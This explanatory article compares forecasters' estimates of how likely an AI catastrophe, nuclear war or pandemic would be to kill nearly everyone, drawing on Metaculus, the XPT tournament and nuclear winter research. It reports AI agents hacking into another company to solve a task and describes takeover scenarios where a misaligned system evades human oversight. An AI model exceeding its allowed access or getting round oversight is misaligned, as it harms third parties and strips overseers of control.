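# The chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, compared with nuclear war and pandemics

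## What the estimate says and what it does not

Forecasters who consider how severe a global catastrophe would be usually think one caused by artificial intelligence (AI) would be far more likely to kill nearly everyone than a nuclear war or a pandemic would. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post a probability for a future event, the median forecast in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) was a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The median for an AI catastrophe has ranged from 30% to 68% over time.

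The AI figure has not settled. The 68% dates from when 226 people had answered the question, and their mean was 60%. The median on Metaculus was 57% with 230 forecasters and 30% with 309. The nuclear median has barely moved, but the mean was 11.2% with 191 forecasters, so some people must have given answers well above 5%. Even at its lowest, the AI median is six times the nuclear one. Nobody can check these forecasts against events yet, because the questions stay open until the end of 2099.

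Both numbers are conditional on a catastrophe happening. They concern only how it ends, and much confusion comes from reading them as something else.

### The terms and the formula

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of the academic literature, gives two of the competing definitions. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the lower standard but not the higher one. Metaculus also uses the 10% threshold but requires the deaths to occur within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths in that time.

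Near-extinction is a fall in the population of at least 95%, which would leave at most about 400 million people alive. Extinction is the death of every human, though some forecasting questions count a population below 5,000 as extinct. People often confuse the two, even though 400 million is 80,000 times 5,000.

A hazard is a cause of catastrophe, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or AI. The conditional severity of a hazard is the probability that a catastrophe from it ends in near-extinction or extinction, given that the catastrophe happens. It follows from two ordinary probabilities:

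P(near-extinction | catastrophe) = P(near-extinction) / P(catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "given". In the general rule for conditional probability, the numerator is the chance that both events happen. Here that is just the chance of near-extinction, because anything that kills 95% of people has also killed 10% of them. Both probabilities must refer to the same hazard and the same period.

The time limit matters because a population could nearly die out without ever losing 10% within five years. If it shrank by 2% a year, for example, it would be down by 95% after about 150 years. Metaculus avoids this problem by defining a near-extinction as a fall of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. Both counts therefore exclude a slow decline, whatever its cause.

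Suppose hazard A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and a conditional severity of 2%, meaning a 2% chance of near-extinction if the catastrophe happens. For hazard B, the figures are 2% and 30%. In a thousand such centuries, we would expect A to cause 100 catastrophes, including 2 near-extinctions, and B to cause 20, including 6 near-extinctions. B is therefore three times as likely as A to cause near-extinction this century (0.6% against 0.2%), even though it is only a fifth as likely to cause a catastrophe.

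A can still kill more people on average. Suppose each milder catastrophe kills 20% of humanity and each near-extinction kills 95%. Over the thousand centuries, A then kills an average of a little over 2% of the population per century, and B kills less than 1%. Conditional severity alone therefore doesn't settle which one to work on. Someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible could reasonably choose A, and someone who cares most about whether humanity survives could reasonably choose B.

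### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

A different kind of estimate reached a wide public in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, then told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said that it was very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1% and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

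Hubinger and Hinton estimated the overall chance of extinction from AI, which includes futures where no catastrophe happens. The chance that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone if one happened also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of an AI catastrophe of any size is 12%, such a catastrophe would have an 83% chance of killing everyone. If the chance of a catastrophe is instead 50%, that figure falls to 20%. It cannot fall below the overall chance of extinction, because the chance of a catastrophe cannot exceed 100%. Anyone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade must therefore accept at least a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe in that decade would kill everyone, which is twice the Metaculus median for nuclear war.

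A low overall chance that AI kills nearly everyone is compatible with a high chance that an AI catastrophe would do so if one began. In *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, a Metaculus question posed by lbiii (2024), 76 forecasters put the chance at 2%. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has called doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That remark does not address what LeCun would expect if an AI catastrophe had already begun.

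Another question in the Ragnarök series, whether AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs, is easy to misread because it is also conditional. The Metaculus forecast, from 468 people, was 25%. This is AI's share of all catastrophes and does not measure how many people an AI catastrophe would kill.

The chance of an AI takeover is another separate quantity. Developers shape a modern AI system by training it, but its goals may differ from the ones they had in mind. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* explains that alignment broadly means making increasingly capable systems behave as humans intend. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. There are already small cases of AI systems overstepping their bounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that in the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents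 (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside OpenAI hacked into another company as a means of solving a problem.

In an AI takeover, misaligned systems would gain effectively all power over human affairs. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, this might start when a very capable system that is not fully aligned treats human oversight as an obstacle to its goal and gets around it. Current systems cannot do this on the scale of a whole society, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites. The worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans.

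An AI takeover is a change in who holds power, and people might survive it. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes loss of control from mass death in a statement that appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently without more robust alignment, and says that if this happens, "then most people could die". He predicts the loss of control but describes the deaths only as a possible result, and "most people" is a much lower threshold than 95%.

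Press reports do not always distinguish between AI takeover and human extinction. Fortune quoted Hinton as saying in an earlier interview that there was a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", but Axios gives the same range as his estimate of human extinction. If that range were right for both, and extinction could happen only through a takeover, then a takeover would have to kill everyone nearly every time, which is one of the main points in dispute.

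Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future. An AI takeover would cause it quickly, but it could also happen gradually, with no decisive moment. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people are already giving AI a growing share of power as it takes over work across the economy and society. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay for Imagining the Digital Future, describes both a sudden "rogue AI" event and a gradual route, and calls it plausibly more likely than not that humanity will be disempowered and go extinct. Extinction is a further claim, because people could lose control over their future and still be alive.

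The term "existential catastrophe" covers all of these endings. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Bostrom's definition, in which an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A world in which eight billion people lived on in comfort, but with no say in anything that mattered and no prospect of regaining it, could well count as an existential catastrophe. Because no one would have died, it would add nothing to conditional severity.

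The popular shorthand "p(doom)" is also ambiguous. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10% to 25%, which International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes as an estimate for civilisational catastrophe. His range is similar to Hubinger's number, but Amodei and Hubinger may be estimating the chances of quite different events.

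### What has to be true for the estimate to hold

The comparison depends in part on a low figure for the other hazards, which assumes that they would leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that to end the species, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans everywhere they live, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and outpace every attempt to learn and respond. The review finds nuclear war unlikely to do this directly and identifies no credible pathway by which a natural pandemic would do it as the main cause. Engineered diseases are a harder case. Not every source separates AI from the other hazards as sharply as Metaculus does. A Lancet commission on threats to health, whose findings Common Dreams reported in *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, says both nuclear war and the misuse of AI have "extinction potential"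 this century. But that is a judgement about what could happen at the extreme, and two hazards that could both cause extinction may differ greatly in how often a catastrophe of each kind would do so.

An AI would also have to reach the people whom a war or a disease would miss. Hinton mentioned biological viruses and cyberattacks to the BBC, along with "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to", as quoted by NDTV. Optimists reply, according to the Los Angeles Times, that even the strongest AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would give people a way to stop the most dangerous attempts.

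Hinton's "if it wanted to" is a separate assumption, because an AI able to hunt down the last survivors might have no reason to do so. An AI could still kill people without hating them, however. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's scenario, a misaligned system changes the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, and people die because its plans gave no weight to their survival. The high estimate holds only if a motive to kill people, or indifference to their survival, is common among the AI systems that could act on it.

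Last, milder AI catastrophes have to be comparatively rare, because conditional severity is the share of the total catastrophe risk that comes from near-extinction. AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen or help a crisis escalate into war, and either might kill a tenth of humanity without coming close to killing everyone. Hazard B has a 0.6% chance of near-extinction and a 1.4% chance of something milder. If the chance of something milder were 11.4% instead, B's conditional severity would drop from 30% to 5%, the same as the Metaculus median for nuclear war, but the chance of near-extinction would not change.

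## What forecasters have said about each hazard

Three groups have estimated both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of extinction or near-extinction for several hazards: participants at a 2008 Oxford conference, forecasters on Metaculus since 2018, and contestants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. From each group's estimates, we can work out the chance that a catastrophe of each kind, if it happened, would kill nearly everyone. In all three groups, this chance is much higher for AI than for nuclear war, but the figures for AI range from 18% to 100%.

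### The people and the questions

The oldest figures come from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal survey of participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. For each of eight kinds of disaster, participants gave their best guess of the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. A billion people was about 15% of humanity at the time, close to the 10% threshold that later forecasters used, although the survey had no five-year limit. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

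Metaculus uses the 10% and 95% falls in population described earlier as its thresholds. Its forecasters estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the chance that a particular hazard would be the cause, and the chance that a catastrophe from that hazard would kill 95% of people. Multiplying the three gives the chance of near-extinction from that hazard. Metaculus has also calculated a version of these forecasts that gives more weight to people who did well on questions that have since been settled.

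The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The rest were experts. Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* lists 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 who study extinction threats in general.

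XPT participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of 16, each made up of either superforecasters or experts. Team members could see and comment on each other's forecasts. Participants voted for the most informative comments, and the best won prizes of $1,000. Later the organisers formed mixed teams of superforecasters and experts. Each team wrote a wiki explaining its forecasts, read another team's wiki and could then update its forecasts.

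In the XPT, a catastrophe meant a hazard killing more than 10% of humans within five years, much as on Metaculus. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. In the table below, the domain-expert figures for each hazard come from specialists in that hazard, such as AI experts for AI.

| Forecasters | Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Conditional severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
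| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 (a billion deaths; extinction) | Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| | Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| | Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| | Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Metaculus, weighted, September 2023 (10% deaths; 95% deaths) | AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| | Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2.1% |
| | Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 4.6% |
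| Metaculus, unweighted, latest values (10% deaths; 95% deaths) | AI | | | 30% |
| | Nuclear war | | | 5% |
| | Any biological catastrophe (2024) | | | 8% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 (10% deaths; population below 5,000) | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| | Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| | Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 (10% deaths; population below 5,000) | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
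| | Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |

The unweighted Metaculus figures are direct answers to the conditional question. The figures for the Oxford survey and the XPT are each one median divided by another, and this ratio may not match what the typical participant believed.

### AI compared with nuclear war

The gap between AI and nuclear war is smallest among the XPT's domain experts, whose figure for AI is 3.6 times their figure for nuclear war. The ratio is about ten for both the Oxford participants and the XPT superforecasters, and it is largest, at 26, in the weighted Metaculus forecasts.

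The XPT superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), yet they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. So a forecaster can consider an AI catastrophe more severe than a nuclear one without considering it more likely. The domain experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause both a catastrophe and extinction.

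Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Most of that disagreement was about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all. If one did happen, the superforecasters' medians imply an 18% chance that it would cause extinction, and the experts' imply 25%. For nuclear war, the equivalent figures were both low, but they differed more, by a factor of almost four.

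The nuclear forecasts give some support to the idea that specialists exaggerate their own hazard. The nuclear experts' medians imply a severity of 6.9%, compared with 2.4% for experts in other specialised fields. The figure for generalists who study extinction threats is 9.7%, close to the 10% from Oxford. The groups were small, with 13 nuclear experts and about 15 generalists, but none of their figures for nuclear war reached even the superforecasters' 18% for AI.

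The general public is more pessimistic about nuclear war. In a survey of 478 members of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimates were a 10% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from one. Together, these imply a 20% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would cause extinction, about ten times the superforecasters' figure. The belief that nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors is common among forecasters and nuclear specialists, but not everyone shares it.

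The choice of question can also narrow or even reverse the gap. Metaculus' *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >1,000 detonations, will humanity be extinct* is one of several questions about very large nuclear wars. Forecasters gave a 57% chance that such a war would kill more than 4 billion people within ten years, a 37% chance that fewer than 400 million people would be alive 50 years after it, and a 4% chance that humanity would be extinct by then. The 37% is higher than the latest median for AI.

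This is partly because this question is conditional on a nuclear war near the top of the scale, while the Ragnarök question is conditional on any nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. A question conditional on the most capable possible AI system turning on humanity would presumably get a higher number too. The 50-year question also seems to count a small population whatever the cause, so a later AI catastrophe could contribute to the 37%.

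Still, the answers are hard to reconcile. Suppose every war with more than 1,000 detonations counts as a nuclear catastrophe and 37% of such wars end in near-extinction. If only 5% of all nuclear catastrophes end that way, wars of that size can make up at most 14% of nuclear catastrophes (0.05 / 0.37). Anyone who thinks a nuclear war that kills 800 million people would usually be an all-out exchange would therefore have to raise the 5% or lower the 37%. The mismatch may arise only because different people answered the two questions, but the low nuclear figure is less secure than its stability on Metaculus suggests.

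### AI compared with pandemics and other technologies

The conditional severity of engineered disease is 20% in the Oxford survey, 4.6% in the weighted Metaculus forecasts and 1.3% among the XPT superforecasters. In each case, the figure for AI is between 5 and 14 times as high. The Oxford participants and Metaculus forecasters rated an engineered pandemic as more severe than a nuclear war, but the superforecasters' medians imply a slightly higher severity for nuclear war.

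Natural pandemics show the steepest drop in estimated probability as the death toll rises. The Oxford participants gave a 60% chance that the biggest natural pandemic before 2100 would kill at least a million people, which COVID-19 has since done. They gave a 5% chance of at least a billion deaths and a 0.05% chance of extinction. These estimates imply that one in a hundred natural pandemics that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 1% from natural pathogens and 0.8% from engineered ones.

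The Metaculus median for any global biological catastrophe, natural or engineered, was 8% in autumn 2024. This is higher than the weighted figure for engineered pathogens alone, although including natural pandemics should lower the number. The difference is small enough to be noise, and it hardly affects the comparison with AI, for which the median was 65% at the time.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, also has high estimates. The Metaculus median for a catastrophe caused by nanotechnology was 46.9% with 77 forecasters, which is higher than the latest figure for AI. The Oxford medians imply 50% for nanotechnology weapons and 50% for nanotechnology accidents. For catastrophes from "other risk", a category that names no particular hazard, the Metaculus median was 23.9% with 30 forecasters.

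Unfamiliarity may explain some of the severity that forecasters assign to nanotechnology and AI catastrophes, but not all of it. Wars and natural pandemics have a long record of killing some people and sparing others, while nobody has seen a catastrophe caused by nanotechnology or AI. Forecasters may therefore picture only the most extreme forms of these hazards and overlook the milder ones. But engineered pandemics are also unfamiliar at this scale, and forecasters rate them much closer to nuclear war than to AI.

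Nanotechnology also shows that a hazard can have a high severity but a low overall risk. In 2008, the Oxford participants gave nanotechnology weapons a 10% chance of killing a billion people and a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as they gave AI. By September 2023, the weighted Metaculus forecast was down to 0.02% for a nanotechnology catastrophe and 0.01% for near-extinction. The implied severity was 50% in both cases.

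### Why the figures for AI differ so much

The Oxford figure of 100% is the least believable. Taken literally, it would mean that AI could not kill a billion people without killing everyone, and probably few participants believed that. Both medians can be 5% even if most participants gave a lower number for extinction than for a billion deaths, especially if they chose round numbers. The question also covered only deaths from "superintelligent AI", which leaves out accidents and attacks involving weaker systems, the most likely sources of a milder catastrophe.

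The Oxford participants gave AI a 10% chance of killing at least a million people. If the threshold for a catastrophe is lowered to a million deaths, the severity of AI is 50%, while that of nuclear war falls from 10% to 3.3% and that of an engineered pandemic from 20% to 6.7%. AI still ranks highest, by a proportionally wider margin than before.

The forecasts also use different thresholds, so a catastrophe that left 50 million survivors would count as a near-extinction on Metaculus but not as extinction in the XPT. This may explain part of the difference between the superforecasters' 18% and the much higher figures that Metaculus forecasters gave at around the same time. The choice of threshold probably matters more for nuclear war than for AI. In the questions about wars with more than 1,000 detonations, the chance of a population below 400 million was nine times the chance of extinction.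 If something similar holds for smaller nuclear wars, the gap between AI and nuclear war would be narrower at the 95% threshold than it is in the XPT.

#### The fall on Metaculus

The Metaculus figure for AI was fairly steady for several years. The weighted forecasts imply a severity of 51% in June 2022 and 55% in September 2023. Over those 15 months, during which ChatGPT came out, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe doubled from 3.06% to 6.16%, and the chance of near-extinction rose from 1.56% to 3.39%.

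Weighting forecasters by their track record also made little difference. The early unweighted medians were 57% and 68%, so the better forecasters were at most slightly less pessimistic than the rest.

The unweighted median was still 65% in autumn 2024, so most of its fall to 30% came later. Metaculus gives no reason for the fall, and nobody has listed any key factors in the space for them on the question page.

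New forecasters are unlikely to account for the whole change. The median fell from 57% to 30% as the number of forecasters rose from 230 to 309. Suppose every answer counted equally and nobody revised theirs. Even if all 79 newcomers answered 30% or less, the median could have fallen that far only if about a third of the earlier forecasters had also answered 30% or less. More likely, some people lowered their forecasts, or the median gives more weight to recent answers.

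Regardless of who caused the fall, the median alone can't show whether forecasters now think an AI catastrophe would be easier to survive or only expect more catastrophes of a moderate size.

#### The effect of the deadline

Conditional severity, the chance that a catastrophe would cause extinction, also depends on the forecast period. For the XPT superforecasters, it was about 1% for AI by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. It rose because their median forecast for extinction grew faster than their median for an AI catastrophe, which went from 0.01% to 0.73% and then to 2.13%.

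The figure for 2100 includes the early decades, when severity is low. Subtracting the forecasts for 2050 from those for 2100 leaves 1.4 percentage points for a catastrophe in the second half of the century and about 0.35 for extinction, or a severity of 25%. This is a rough estimate, because a catastrophe in the 2040s could lead to extinction in the 2050s. It does suggest that the superforecasters expected a catastrophe caused by late-century AI to be far more lethal than one caused by the AI of the 2020s.

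Severity also rises over time for nuclear war, but on a smaller scale. The superforecasters' medians imply a severity of 0.2% for the period to 2030, 0.5% to 2050 and 1.9% to 2100. Nuclear weapons are a mature technology, so improvements in them probably don't explain the whole rise. A simpler explanation is that extinction takes time. If a war broke out in 2029 and the last survivors died in 2035, it would count as a catastrophe by 2030 but not as an extinction by then. The same delay must explain some of the rise for AI.

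For every date, the superforecasters thought a catastrophe caused by AI was more likely to end in extinction than one caused by nuclear war, by a factor of about 5 for 2030 and nearly 10 for 2100. They also thought AI was more likely overall to cause extinction by 2100, but that nuclear war was about ten times as likely as AI to do so by 2030.

These forecasts date from just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If someone now expects very capable AI decades earlier than the superforecasters did, they have reason to apply the superforecasters' late-century figure to a much earlier date.

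### Evidence from 2026

The most recent large survey, the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The institute reported no forecasts of extinction, so the results can't be used to calculate the chance that such a catastrophe would cause extinction.

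The forecasts do update the other half of the calculation, the chance of a catastrophe. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the chances were 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years.

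Even the 10% is slightly below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. The two groups are different people, so this is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, but there is no sign of a large increase in worry. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the slow version is 2%, the chance of extinction from one cannot be higher than 2%.

The panel also forecast much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The forecasts for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 were much lower, at 1% in the slow version and 5% in the rapid one. Roughly, then, the experts expected no global catastrophe in at least nine in ten futures where AI causes a serious disaster. The high severity of AI in the other studies applies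 only to catastrophes that have already killed more than a billion people or a tenth of humanity, not to every AI accident.

The institute also calculated what share of each person's total catastrophic risk came from AI. The median expert's share was about 67% in the rapid version and 30% in the slow one. Like the 25% on Metaculus, this share concerns the cause of a catastrophe, not its severity. Calculating the share for each person before taking the median is sounder than dividing one median by another, and the XPT and Oxford figures would be easier to trust if they had been calculated this way. For the rapid version, both methods give about 67%, since the experts' medians were 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause.

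The other new evidence from 2026 is the Lancet commission's report, published in October, which sorted hundreds of threats into a four-tier pyramid. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* quotes the commission's description of the top tier, which covers threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100. These are "nuclear conflict with nuclear famine" and the malicious use of AI, including to develop bioweapons. Naturally occurring pandemics are one tier down, among 15 major catastrophic threats that also include obesity and air pollution.

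The placement of natural pandemics fits the other forecasts. The shared tier for AI and nuclear war does not contradict them, since it reflects only what each could do at the extreme. The commission considered only people's malicious use of AI against other people, so it left out the misaligned systems that worry many of those who expect AI to be the more lethal hazard. It also counted bioweapons made with the help of AI under AI, including some disasters that another forecaster would call engineered pandemics.

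According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the commission estimated that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, roughly the same as natural pandemics or obesity. The forecasters who worked with the commission showed "wide divergence" on AI, and the estimate is theoretical because no malicious AI event has yet happened on a global scale.

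10.4 billion healthy years is a little more than one year per person alive today. Extinction would take decades from each person, so the estimate must reflect either a much milder event or a small chance of a very severe one. Obesity can match that total because it takes a few years from a great many people and will almost certainly continue to.

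## Why nuclear war and pandemics are expected to leave survivors

Nuclear war and pandemics could each kill billions of people, but forecasters still give them low severity ratings because they expect many others to survive. Avoiding near-extinction would require about 400 million survivors, while avoiding extinction as the XPT defines it would require only 5,000. Some of the best reasons to expect survivors are evidence against extinction but do little to rule out near-extinction.

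### From warheads to famine

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist known for work on nuclear winter, says that nuclear explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would. The estimate comes from the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Even 400 million deaths would be only half the number needed to count as a global catastrophe today, so most of the danger lies in what happens after the explosions.

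Burning cities would produce huge amounts of smoke. Some fires might grow into firestorms, which are so intense that they suck in air at ground level and drive it upwards. Rain soon removes smoke from the lower atmosphere. But as *Public health and nuclear winter* explains, there is no rain in the stratosphere, the layer above the clouds, so soot that gets there stays up for years. It spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight, making the surface colder and drier. Harvests then fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

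Smoke from wildfires has risen this high. The Australian fires of 2019 put 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, of which only 2.5% was soot (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*). The smallest nuclear war that researchers commonly model produces 5 million tonnes of soot, over 200 times as much soot as those fires put there.

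The best-known estimate of the resulting famine is a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues. As ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, they found that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They modelled how six amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on its own food to the end of the second year. The table shows their results for five wars between India and Pakistan, followed in the last row by a war between the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

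| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Both groups as a share of 6.7 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 15% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 23% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 33% |
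| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 40% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 85% |

The last column assumes that the two groups don't overlap. On that assumption, the smallest war does not count as a global catastrophe, and the largest leaves about a billion people alive. Two-thirds of those survivors would have to die for the war to count as a near-extinction. The Metaculus forecasters who gave very large wars a 37% chance of leading to near-extinction must therefore expect either many deaths that this model doesn't include or a later disaster.

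The model's death toll may be too low. It includes deaths only through the end of the second year, but in the largest war crop production is lowest, about 90% below normal, three to four years after the fighting. It also covers only the effects of soot, and a country that had lost its factories, ports and power stations would have trouble growing food even in normal weather.

The estimated toll could also be much too high, because Xia's team assumed that all international food trade would stop and that people would adapt only a little. If people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel, cites later work by Rivers and colleagues that allows for continued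 trade and a rapid switch to other foods. Rivers and colleagues concluded that many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths could be prevented. These foods could include seaweed, greenhouse crops and protein grown in bioreactors.

Jehn sees no physical barrier to feeding everyone but doubts that countries would cooperate well enough to do it. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, a far smaller shock, export bans started to spread from country to country. Countries seem unlikely to behave better after a nuclear war, so famine would probably kill many people. But nearly everyone would die only if both the climate effects and the human response were close to the worst case.

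### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Every row of the table assumes that a certain amount of soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree sharply about whether it would. They largely agree that it would cool the whole planet if it did, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025).

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the work of the two main teams. Mills and colleagues, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and two universities, concluded that a war between India and Pakistan would cause a nuclear winter, but Reisner and colleagues, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, concluded that it would not. The teams assumed different sources of soot and different kinds of fire after a nuclear explosion over a city.

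The Los Alamos team simulated the fire itself and did not get a firestorm. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and others objected that the simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run. They also pointed out that it omitted the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into cloud, which helps smoke rise. In its *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team reported further runs with a range of fuel loads and argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. The team also noted that it had assumed all the fuel turned into soot, which sets an upper limit on the amount of soot.

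However, the team agreed that the missing heat needed more research. Jehn lists a 2022 study by Tarshish and Romps on how this heat helps soot reach the stratosphere, which weakens the case for relying on simulations that omit the heat. Jehn also complains that outside researchers can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code to check the results. The argument about concrete may not apply to American suburbs full of timber houses.

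Other models suggest a milder or shorter nuclear winter than the most alarming studies do. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, found that the soot would affect sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Cheung and colleagues used a Canadian climate model that had not been used for nuclear war before to simulate 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of the soot came down within a year. From the sixth to the fifteenth year, the world averaged about 0.6 °C cooler than normal with 24 million tonnes and about 0.2 °C cooler with 12 million. Doubling the soot more than tripled the lasting cooling because a larger share rose high enough to stay up. Small wars may therefore be a poor guide to very large ones, and the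 model became unstable above about 40 million tonnes.

The most authoritative recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not settle the matter. The US Congress requested the review, and its committee examined each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, but did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. The committee found the most uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond, and warned that uncertainty builds up from one step to the next. It proposed four scenarios for future research, the largest with 2,000 warheads. That is less than half the 4,400 in the worst case above, partly because the committee assumed each country would hold back half its stockpile. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same subject in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

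Both sides of the debate over nuclear winter have been accused of bias, though the accusations don't settle how much of a modern city would burn. Ross argues that weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down nuclear winter, because a country that would starve after its own successful attack could not credibly threaten to strike first. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some XPT participants suspected the opposite bias, because most research on nuclear winter seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control. The participants could not tell whether the campaigning or the findings came first.

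Someone who doubts nuclear winter should give a much lower chance of a nuclear catastrophe, but not necessarily a much lower chance that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. Even in the largest war in the table, direct deaths come to only about 5% of humanity. If large amounts of soot never reach the stratosphere, most nuclear wars would not be global catastrophes, and they would drop out of the calculation. A nuclear war that had killed 800 million people would probably have caused a serious famine.

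### The Southern Hemisphere and remote islands

XPT teams who considered extinction from nuclear war unlikely often argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. The National Academies' scenarios support the first point, since every target in them is north of the equator.

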